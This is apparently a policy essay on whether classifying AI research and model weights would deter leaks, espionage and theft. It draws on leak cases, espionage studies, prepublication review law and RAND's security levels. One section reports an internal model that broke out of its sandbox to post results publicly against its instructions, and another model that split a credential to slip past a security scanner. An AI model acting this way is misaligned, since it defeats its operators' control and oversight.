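President Trump's first administration received 120 leak referrals in 2017, 88 in 2018, 71 in 2019 and 55 in the first nine months of 2020, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021). Several seem to match known prosecutions. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations until early 2018, said that more of the new referrals were too weak to justify opening a case. An earlier article in The Intercept (2021) describes the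 crackdown as an attempt to make officials afraid of talking to reporters, and cites a 2019 indictment in which prosecutors wrote that they hoped to "deter" others.

Publicizing failed investigations could encourage leaks. In the early 2000s, Fox News reported that only two government employees had been convicted of leaking classified information to the media in fifty years. The law professor Jonathan Turley said that past investigations had tended to embolden leakers.

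When the FBI explained to Congress why so few referrals produced results, it said the most common problem was that agencies failed to identify everybody who had authorized access to the information (quoted in Secrecy News, 2010). Without a list of possible suspects, investigators don't know whom to investigate. Need-to-know rules therefore help with deterrence as well as prevention. If 2,000 people can open a document describing a training method, any one of them can reasonably hope to leak it anonymously, but if only eight can, each of them can expect the FBI to question them within days.

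A company can keep a short access list and log who opens each file without classifying anything. Doing so would also raise *p* under the trade secret laws, but only for people those laws cover.

### Why prosecutors drop cases

Prosecutors may decide not to charge a suspect because a trial could reveal more than the leak did. Before the Justice Department investigates a leak, it asks the agency whose information leaked eleven questions, including whether the published information is true and whether the government could declassify it for a trial. By prosecuting, the government may confirm the story and have to discuss the secret in front of a jury. A defendant can press the government to drop the case by threatening to bring up other secrets in his defense, a tactic known as "graymail".

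Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with this problem. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the trial, the judge can let prosecutors give the defense a summary of a classified document instead of the document itself.
2. The defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to reveal.
3. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one, whether the defendant may use that information.
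4. If he may, prosecutors can offer a substitute, such as a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself.
5. If no substitute is good enough, the Attorney General can still block the disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss the charges.

The Act lets the government find out what a trial would reveal before committing to one. But it doesn't let a jury convict a defendant on evidence he never sees, so the government must sometimes choose between keeping a secret and punishing the person who leaked it.

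Cases about stolen model weights should be fairly easy to handle under these rules, because prosecutors can show that a file was classified and that the defendant copied it without revealing the weights themselves. A case about a training method that the defendant explained over dinner is much harder. His lawyers will want to prove that the method was already in published papers, and they can't do that without comparing it with the papers in detail. To be useful to them, a summary might have to include the important step, which a rival lab might also want to learn. Judges can also protect secrets in trade secret trials, so classification doesn't clearly make such a case easier to bring.

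### Winner, Schulte, Teixeira and Snowden

People who have gone to prison for leaking classified information knew it was illegal. They had clearances, and the government had trained them and made them sign nondisclosure agreements.

Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, mailed a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack the 2016 election. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her in June 2017, before the story came out. She pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

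Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had fallen out with his colleagues and managers, gave WikiLeaks a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA didn't discover the theft until about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the collection in March 2017. If he had instead sold the tools to a foreign government, the CIA might never have discovered the theft. The first jury couldn't agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing child sexual abuse material.

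Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared hundreds of pages of military secrets with friends in an online chat group. His supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but he kept his access. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, and a maximum sentence of 20 years probably wouldn't have stopped him if he never thought about the risk of 15. If his supervisors had taken away his access, he couldn't have continued.

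Long prison sentences don't punish insiders who escape arrest, as Edward Snowden has. He copied an enormous number of documents while working for an NSA contractor and left the country before his name became public in 2013. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has stayed in Russia, where American authorities can't arrest him. Exile is also a punishment, but a mild one for someone who would be happy to live abroad. Linwei Ding might have escaped too if the FBI had searched his home a day or two later.

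Technology has made it easier both to leak and to catch leakers. Snowden could copy more in a short time than anyone could have photocopied in years, but The Intercept notes that agencies' computers now record who opens and prints documents. An AI company can keep the same records.

### The atomic spies

Wartime espionage was punishable by death, but the Soviet Union still had several spies in the Manhattan Project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that they made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees and reports that they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

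Klaus Fuchs had fled the Nazis as a communist student and offered his help to Soviet intelligence while working on the bomb in Britain. Ted Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He said the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon, and that it shouldn't have to face blackmail from countries that had one. Both men gave Moscow information about the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design wasn't an American trick.

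After the war, American codebreakers discovered both spies by reading old Soviet cables. Fuchs, by then back in Britain, confessed because his interrogator repeatedly let him believe he could keep his job if he did, and a court sentenced him to 14 years. Hall admitted nothing. The US government let him go because it didn't want to reveal that it was reading the cables and couldn't use secret evidence in court, so *p* turned out to be zero for him even though *S* could have been a death sentence.

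Spies were also less likely to be caught during the war than they should have been. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for finding them and disliked each other. General Groves worried a lot about Congress learning how much the project cost. He later said that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions instead of disloyalty.

The spies made a difference, though historians disagree about how much. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. David Holloway thinks the spies saved it two or three years, because it could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952. Michael Gordin is less sure that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything so carefully, but he agrees that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier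 than inventing one. Still, the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and would have got the bomb fairly soon without espionage.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that most of the atomic spies acted from ideology because the severe penalties deterred people who only wanted money. It predicts that paid spying will be more common in private AI companies, where the penalties are lower. If that is right, classifying AI should deter many people who would sell secrets for cash. But communism was unusually popular among educated people in the 1930s and 1940s, which could explain the atomic spies' motives even if the penalties had no effect.

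### Why Americans spy

Herbig's study is a better test because it covers 209 Americans who committed espionage and related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Money was the sole or main motive for 44 percent of those who started before 1980, 63 percent of those who started in the 1980s, and 37 percent of those who started later. Most of them were stealing government secrets, and some risked life in prison, so severe penalties don't eliminate paid spying.

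The essay on atomic spies also argues that people who spy on governments for money tend to be less capable, since only the irrational or desperate would take the risk. That may be true of the average paid spy, but the Navy's John Walker and the CIA's Aldrich Ames each made more than a million dollars from espionage, and Walker spied for nearly two decades.

Money isn't always a simple motive, either. Ames needed to pay off debts, but he later said the money proved he was "not a failure". Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three convicted spies and thought an unbearable sense of failure lay behind their greed. Someone in that state may not weigh the expected penalty, *p* × *S*, carefully.

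Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 35 percent of the people who started spying after 1989, up from 18 percent in the 1980s. Disgruntlement was the main motive for another 15 percent, and often accompanied other motives. Of the recent spies whose payments are known, 68 percent received no money, often because the FBI caught them before they could deliver anything.

Of the 186 people in the study who committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, 134 (72 percent) had a security clearance when they began. A person can therefore pass the investigation, learn exactly what the penalties are, and still betray the secret. People without clearances rarely get near classified information, so the figure isn't evidence that clearances make people more likely to spy. It also doesn't show how many spies the vetting kept out.

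The sentences are often shorter than people imagine. Nearly half of those who began offending after 1989 received no prison sentence or one of less than five years, although four received life. This group includes people convicted of export violations and other related crimes, so an engineer who gave classified weights to a foreign government might receive a considerably longer sentence.

### The people who never leaked

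It is hard to judge deterrence from a list of spies because the list includes only people who weren't deterred. If 200 people betrayed their country, the penalties might have stopped ten others or ten thousand. Herbig points out that at least 97 Americans attempted espionage or related crimes after the convicted spy Christopher Boyce publicly described how spying had ruined his life, but that count doesn't show how many people heard him and decided against it.

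This objection is correct, so the fact that Schulte and Teixeira ignored the penalties doesn't prove that penalties are useless. But the objection doesn't show that heavier penalties work either, because neither their supporters nor their opponents can count the people penalties have deterred.

Changes in leak referrals over time might have shown whether penalties deter insiders if other things had stayed the same, but they didn't. According to FAS, referrals fell from 55 in 2013 to 18 in 2015. They could have fallen because the Obama administration's prosecutions scared people, or because the Justice Department had said in July 2013 that it would explore having agencies deal with leakers themselves, for example by withdrawing their clearances. Referrals then rose to 120 in 2017, with no increase in the maximum sentences. Many of the CIA's referrals that year were about old leaks, so the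 rise partly reflects how eager officials were to report them.

Espionage has the same problem. In Herbig's data, 74 people began spying in the 1980s, compared with 67 in the next 26 years, even though prison sentences generally became lighter. If long sentences were the main deterrent, lighter ones should have led to more spying. But the Soviet Union, the biggest customer, collapsed in 1991, and some people who started recently may not have been caught yet.

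Even if we could count everyone the law has deterred, we couldn't credit classification with all of them. Most AI engineers would never steal their employer's secrets, and many of the rest already fear losing their jobs or going to prison for trade secret theft. Classification deters only the people who would leak despite all that but would stop if the information were classified. Whether classification would stop someone depends a lot on why they want to leak.

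### Four kinds of insider

A *paid recruit* takes secrets because someone offers him money. He already risks prison under trade secret law, so classification would mainly make a long sentence more likely, especially if the buyer was a foreign government.

Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was sentenced to 57 months in prison for supplying secrets to Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China. In a video that the FBI recorded in Kuo's rental car, Bergersen worries that he'll go to jail if anyone finds out he has shared a classified report, but then he lets Kuo copy it. He knew about the penalty but apparently didn't expect to get caught, which suggests how much the odds of detection might matter to an insider.

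Clearance holders must also report foreign contacts, which should make recruits easier to catch, though recruits can lie. Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor in Hawaii, gave military secrets to his Chinese girlfriend and changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

A *person under foreign pressure* might hand over weights because a foreign government has threatened his parents. The threat of prison is unlikely to outweigh that. It could make things worse, because once he has handed over one file, he may be too afraid of prosecution to ask for help. A promise of leniency if he comes forward would probably be more useful than a longer maximum sentence.

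Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 people in Herbig's study, and all five began before 1980. This may not reassure AI companies much, because they employ many foreign citizens whose families live under governments that could threaten them. Herbig studied Americans, and the clearance system tries to keep people with vulnerable relatives away from government secrets.

Classification would deal with this insider mostly by excluding him from the work, and that can backfire. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

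A *job-changer* doesn't think of himself as a thief. After he joins a rival lab, his new colleagues propose an experiment, and he tells them his old lab tried it and it didn't work. Trade secret law is hard to apply to him, but if the result were classified and his new colleagues weren't authorized to know it, he could be committing a felony.

A researcher who moves to another company is probably the easiest insider to deter. He wants a normal career in the United States, has no cause he would risk prison for, and would be terrified of an FBI investigation. His new employer would also be nervous and might tell him to keep quiet. His chance of getting caught would still be low, because a remark in a meeting leaves no trace in his old company's logs. But a cautious person who isn't sure what is classified may avoid the whole subject, including things he is allowed to discuss. Good researchers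 are valuable largely because they have a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and nobody can say how much of that sense came from classified results. Classification might therefore stop many leaks of this kind but also make it harder for researchers to change jobs.

Classification would most change the legal position of a *leaker on principle*, such as someone who believes that AI should be open to everyone, because he would likely face prison instead of a likely lawsuit. By Nagin's account, a change like that should deter people more than adding years to an already long sentence.

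However, some of these leakers are willing to go to prison. Snowden had a clear warning, since his first revelations appeared in the same week that Chelsea Manning, a soldier who had given WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, went on trial. A person who posts the weights with a signed essay has already accepted that *p* is close to 1.

Many more people probably have doubts about their company but don't want to ruin their lives over them. The threat of prison would stop a good number of them from leaking, which is the strongest argument that classification would deter leaks that existing law doesn't. Classification might also stop people from raising legitimate concerns. A federal watchdog warned in 2018 that programs for catching insiders could discourage lawful whistleblowing, according to The Intercept. An engineer who could no longer safely show evidence of wrongdoing to his own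 lawyer might decide not to tell anyone.

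## Careless disclosure and deliberate publication

AI know-how often gets out without anyone stealing it. A researcher presents a paper at a conference, or a job candidate tells a rival lab how she solved a hard problem. Old classmates who work for competing companies talk about work at a party, and RAND's experts were especially worried about this kind of accidental sharing. Sometimes a company puts its model online for anyone to download. Trade secret law has no criminal penalty for carelessness and lets owners publish whatever they like, so classification could change more here than it does for theft.

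Most of the documented slips involve computers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions two from 2025. In January, security researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July, a staff member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Access to a model is worth much less than a copy of its weights, but it could be enough to start distilling the model. The person who leaked the access worked for the government, so putting officials in charge of AI secrets would not eliminate careless leaks.

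Nobody records what people say at parties or in job interviews, so no one can tell how much leaks that way. These leaks could easily matter more than exposed databases, because a single sentence can convey an insight.

### Labs that have already stopped publishing

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, became public through a 2017 paper by Google researchers. In 2025, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, couldn't imagine the lab releasing such a paper, according to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind had started delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's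 *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Other labs also disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* finds that frontier labs no longer report how many parameters their models have. A lab that won't reveal such a basic fact about a model is unlikely to explain its training method.

Chinese companies are more open. According to a press report quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, a preprint found that they consistently published more papers than American companies. A count of papers doesn't measure how useful they were, but the finding is consistent with companies like Moonshot releasing their weights.

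The leading American labs already keep secret much of what their rivals would most like to know, even without classification. They do this to make money, and they can stop whenever it is no longer profitable.

### When the owner loses the right to publish

Classification would take away a company's choice to publish its trade secrets, whether to attract talented researchers, win customers, or hurt a competitor that charges for the same thing.

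This is arguably the largest change classification makes. Trade secrecy already includes weaker versions of most of the others, such as a company's own access lists, but nothing in trade secret law stops an owner from publishing.

Deliberate publication also matters because several companies often know the same secret. Suppose three labs have each discovered that a certain training method works. If one publishes it, the other two lose the secret no matter how well they guard it. A valid classification order covering all three would help prevent that.

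Physicists had this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep quiet about research that could lead to an atomic bomb and a French team published anyway. The next year, scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to a history cited by Mark and Scher, German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and relied on heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Voluntary silence can therefore work well, but only if everybody who knows the secret agrees to it.

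The change would matter enormously to an open-weight developer, which could no longer release its main product. It would make little difference to a closed lab at first, since the lab wasn't going to publish its best methods anyway. The government would mostly gain protection in case a closed lab later decided to publish, perhaps because a new chief executive believed in openness or because the lab was struggling to sell its technology. That protection has some value, but it would stop few of the leaks happening at closed labs now.

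### What a researcher with a clearance can publish

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication. After leaving, he published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The U.S. Supreme Court still held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had betrayed a position of trust by skipping the review, and that he had to give the government his profits. By the time the government sued, he had received about $60,000 in advances.

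The Court chose this remedy partly because it avoids the need to discuss secrets at a trial. The government has to prove only that the author published without asking, and doesn't have to show a jury which passages were dangerous or why. Losing the profits from a book is mild compared with prison, but an author who publishes under his own name is almost certain to get caught.

The remedy would be much weaker against an AI researcher who posts a training method online, because scientific papers don't make their authors any money and she would have no profits to give up. A court could still order her to submit her future writing for review, as a lower court ordered Snepp to do, and punish her if she disobeyed. She could also lose her clearance.

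How much she would have to submit depends on which agreement she signed. Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* compares the two main government forms. The standard nondisclosure agreement, which covers every level of classified information, requires her to check with an official before disclosing anything whose status she is unsure about. The agreement for intelligence compartments requires her to submit any writing that describes compartmented information or that she has reason to believe is derived from it. Agencies have often demanded more than either form does. A 2007 CIA rule covered academic journal articles, blogs and letters to the editor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA on Prepublication Review* (2008).

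In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence set a common standard for the intelligence agencies. People with access to classified intelligence must submit for review, before publication, anything that a fully informed person might reasonably think contains it or derives from it. A similar standard for AI could be a heavy burden. A former spy can write about something else, but a researcher who spent five years on classified training methods would use what she learned in nearly every later paper.

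The intelligence agencies are supposed to "strive" to finish most reviews within 30 business days, or 90 days for a book. That is faster than DeepMind's six-month embargo, so delay isn't necessarily what makes government review worse. But an agency that misses the target only has to send the author an update every four weeks, and some book reviews have taken years. Even after approval, the Justice Department can prosecute the author if the reviewers missed something.

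Five former public servants challenged this system in a lawsuit described in the ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines*, and an appeals court ruled against them. Unredacted's *SCOTUS Will Not Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. The duty to submit can therefore last for life, even after a researcher moves to a university or a startup. In his dissent in Snepp's case, Justice John Paul Stevens compared the agreement to a contract not to compete with a former employer. The majority replied that private competition law was irrelevant. California's reluctance to enforce noncompete agreements would therefore probably not help the researcher.

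A Just Security article reports that many people, including one of its authors, have turned down national security jobs because of the lifetime review requirement. AI researchers who care about publishing might do the same, and they have plenty of other offers.

### What happens to careless people

Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with losing secrets through gross negligence. In 2016 the FBI director, James Comey, said Hillary Clinton and her aides had been "extremely careless" with classified information in their email, but he recommended against prosecuting anyone.

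Agencies usually deal with leaks themselves, partly to avoid exposing more secrets at a trial. Mark and Scher cite Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, as saying that agencies are advised to pursue administrative investigations and sanctions instead. According to Just Security, these sanctions can include dismissal, loss of clearance and, for former employees, a ban on future government jobs.

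An AI company can already fire a careless employee, so classification would mainly add the threat of losing her clearance. That threat might lead her to turn down a speaking invitation, but it would do little to prevent disclosures she doesn't notice she is making. Banning phones from the lab and keeping secret files off the internet would probably prevent more careless disclosures.

### The hydrogen bomb article

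All of this assumes the author or company has agreed to the rules. The *Progressive* case, over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, shows what can happen when they haven't. Morland had no clearance and had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. The Department of Energy had let him tour weapons plants and interview employees. When the magazine sent the department a draft in 1979, officials asked it not to publish. The editors refused, and the government sued.

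Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he doubted that anybody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because that would take a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could speed up a medium-sized country's program by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left a simple idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year.

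AI companies could make the same argument about their own research. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so a paper won't let an amateur train one, but it might save a well-funded rival several months of failed experiments.

The government would still have a much harder time stopping the publication of an AI paper. In 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren, who blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, thought the most important difference between the two cases was that Congress had passed a law against disclosing nuclear weapons information. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To justify it, the government would have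 to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A judge probably wouldn't find that a slightly better way to train a language model meets that test.

Even the nuclear injunction lasted only about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapons information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government's court filings had confirmed that Morland was basically right. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on September 16.

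The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1. The magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue, and the Justice Department later announced that it wouldn't prosecute anyone. The injunction had stopped one magazine, but it couldn't bind a hobbyist in California whom nobody had sued, and the lawsuit had made people much more interested in the secret.

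### Weights on a foreign website

The government would have a better chance of stopping someone without a clearance from posting weights than from posting a paper. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) starts from the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. An appeals court held that source code can be protected speech because people use it to explain ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning. That reasoning applies less well to model weights, because even experts can't read them and they mostly tell a machine what to do.

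Rozenshtein accepts that posting weights could sometimes be a political statement, such as a protest against AI regulation. He thinks the government would still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and its restriction went no further than necessary. In a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, a court treated the source code as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. A judge might therefore order an American website to take down classified weights.

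The order would have no force in Beijing. Prosecutors could charge the person who runs a foreign site, but they would then have to take him into custody. Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, fought extradition from London for about five years before he pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defense information. By then the documents had been public for more than a decade. Model weights would spread at least as fast, and people would keep using them.

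### AI agents that publish things

An AI system can also disclose a secret without any person deciding to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with an improvement called PowerCool, a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments made toward the end of training.

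OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Its sandbox, the restricted environment it was running in, was supposed to block access to the outside world. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted the method.

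OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited the method, lowering the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. Claude found the OpenAI model's post, used the idea and gave credit. So an algorithmic insight passed from one company's AI to another's without a human leaking it.

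PowerCool was not very valuable, and the only account of the breakout comes from OpenAI, but the same thing could happen with a more valuable method. In another test, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it for including an access credential, the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later. Restricting who may see a file won't work if a model can quietly get around the restrictions.

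A criminal penalty can't deter an AI model, because the model has no career to lose and nobody can send it to prison. Prosecutors would have to charge a person instead, and an engineer who told the model to post only to Slack didn't willfully disclose anything. Prosecutors might argue that it was grossly negligent to run a model known to break out of its sandbox. That could make engineers more careful, which would help a little.

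Security measures are more promising. If the model had run on a network without internet access, as classified work often does, it could not have reached GitHub. But OpenAI improved its defenses without classifying anything. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

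### Flaws that stay secret

OpenAI chose to publish its account of these failures, and other companies can learn from it. If the model had been classified, officials would have had to approve the account first. They might well have objected, since it reveals what the model can do and how its security failed.

In the *Progressive* case, Warren saw no reason why people needed the technical details of a hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. Separating policy from technical details is harder with AI, because people often need the details to debate the policy. To judge whether a model is safe, an outside researcher needs to know what the tests were and how the model behaved, not just that it passed.

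Companies already hide unflattering results without government classification. DeepMind researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In 2025 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). The public can at least complain about a missing report when it knows the model exists, but AI Frontiers points out that policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers of models that companies keep to themselves.

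Classification would make this worse. The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but they can often find another reason. Government reviewers have also held up manuscripts that contained no secrets. Just Security reports that after a career reviewer concluded that a book by John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, no longer contained anything classified, a political appointee started a second review, apparently to delay it. An official who had promoted a classified AI project would be similarly tempted to delay a paper about its failures.

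The government could classify training methods and leave safety findings open, but the two are often hard to separate. A paper explaining how a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive would have to describe the training. A cautious official would probably classify the whole paper, and researchers at other companies might keep using that kind of training without knowing its effect.

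## Theft by foreign state hackers

Most engineers and authors live where American police can arrest them, but a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service usually doesn't. His own government pays him to break into a company's network from an office in a city such as Shanghai or Chengdu. He never signed a nondisclosure agreement, he has no clearance to lose, and refusing the job would probably hurt his career more than an American indictment would.

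The law already covers foreign state hackers. In *United States v. Zehe* (1985), a federal court held that foreigners can violate the Espionage Act through acts committed outside the United States. The defendant, an East German physicist named Alfred Zehe, had been arrested while attending a conference in Boston. Prosecutors can also use the hacking and economic espionage laws, which apply whether or not the stolen files are classified. Classification could raise a hacker's maximum sentence to life, but that matters only if someone can arrest him.

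### How many state hackers the US has caught

In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into Westinghouse, US Steel and other American organizations. It has announced many similar cases since. These are ten of the main ones:

| Announced | Defendants | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | Nuclear, metal and solar companies |
| October 2018 | 10 | Makers of jet engines |
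| December 2018 | 2 | Firms that run other companies' computer systems |
| February 2020 | 4 | The credit bureau Equifax |
| July 2020 | 2 | Technology companies and coronavirus researchers |
| September 2020 | 5 | More than 100 companies, including game makers |
| July 2021 | 4 | Universities, companies and governments |
| March 2024 | 7 | Politicians, companies and critics of China |
| March 2025 | 12 | Dissidents, news organizations and US agencies |
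| July 2025 | 2 | Coronavirus researchers and users of Microsoft's email software |

Prosecutors didn't claim in every case that the Chinese government had ordered the hacking, and two of the jet engine defendants were employees who helped the hackers from inside.

There is no public record of an American trial for any of these 53 people. The only one known to have been arrested is Xu Zewei, whom Italian police detained in Milan in July 2025 at America's request. His lawyer said the police had the wrong man.

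Most state hackers never face charges. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites testimony in which Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, 53 defendants would be about 0.3 percent of them. In the deterrence formula *E* = *p* × *S*, classification would raise *S*, the severity of punishment, for hackers whose *p*, the probability of punishment, is close to zero and who can keep it there by staying in China.

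Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is the exception. He mostly recruited people, though prosecutors also linked him to the hacking of a French engine maker. In 2017 he paid a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China, then began asking him for details of the company's jet engine fan blades. The engineer was by then cooperating with the FBI. In April 2018 Xu traveled to Belgium to meet him, and Belgian police arrested Xu. Belgium later extradited him to the United States, where an Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

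Prosecutors didn't need classification to convict Xu of economic espionage and attempted theft of trade secrets, because the fan blade technology was a trade secret. He served less than seven years before the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. East Germany got Zehe back the same way in 1985. A valuable spy can expect his government to trade for him, so the threat of a long sentence deters him less.

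Indictments can still be useful in diplomacy. In September 2015, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese hacking of companies had been falling since mid-2014, though American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

Classifying AI might weaken this kind of pressure, because American diplomats would have less basis to complain about the theft of a state secret than the theft of a commercial model. The agreement covered theft for commercial advantage but did not prohibit spying on government secrets, which nearly every government does. When Chinese hackers stole the US government's security clearance files, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that America would have done the same given the chance.

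### Why the rules might matter more

So the disclosure penalty does very little against a hacker abroad. Supporters of classification can accept this and point out that classified information must also be kept on systems that are much harder to break into. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold takes roughly this view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), although he has written books about the harms of government secrecy. He calls prosecutions "fundamentally reactive" and wants the government to treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and to keep them in data centers that it audits.

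Four of the technical requirements matter most against hackers.

1. **Isolated networks.** Classified files may not sit on a computer connected to the internet. The government has separate networks for Secret and Top Secret material, and contractors can run closed networks of their own. To move a file between networks of different levels, staff must use an approved transfer system that checks it, and some of these systems physically allow data to travel in only one direction.
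2. **Approved encryption.** If classified data has to cross a public cable, the organization must scramble it with equipment that the NSA has certified, or with two separate layers of commercial encryption in an arrangement that the NSA has approved. Staff have to account for the keys.
3. **Shielded rooms.** Intelligence compartments require a special room that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705, the agencies' standard for walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing. Officials also decide whether the room needs shielding against radio signals that leak from the equipment, a field known as TEMPEST.
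4. **Inspection.** A contractor can't simply declare its system secure. DCSA, the agency that runs background checks, must authorize the system before anyone puts classified files on it, and its inspectors come back to check.

Radio leakage is a real problem for AI. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture (the way its parts fit together) from the power its hardware consumes. It is unclear whether anyone could do this to a frontier model spread over thousands of chips.

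Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A hacker who controls the machine at that moment can read them, so even approved encryption does not fully protect them.

### Matching the rules to RAND's levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff from frontier AI companies, about how to keep weights from being stolen. It defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted for algorithmic insights. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

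| Level | Attack it should stop | Some of the measures | Government standard it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login | None specific to secrets |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | A standard for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defense | Rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information |
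| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, basic TEMPEST protection, four layers | FedRAMP High, for clouds that hold sensitive but unclassified data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers | Protection equivalent to Top Secret intelligence compartments |

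The last column is evidence against the idea that a company needs classification to get serious security. Up to SL4, RAND borrows standards that the government wrote for *unclassified* information. The rules for classified systems appear only at SL5, as one item on a long list. A lab that followed them fully would still lack other measures RAND asks for, such as mathematical verification of key hardware and constant response times, which keep attackers from learning anything from delays.

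The layers show why the upper levels are so demanding. If each layer of defense fails half the time, and they fail independently, the chance that an attacker gets through *n* of them is

*P* = (1/2)ⁿ

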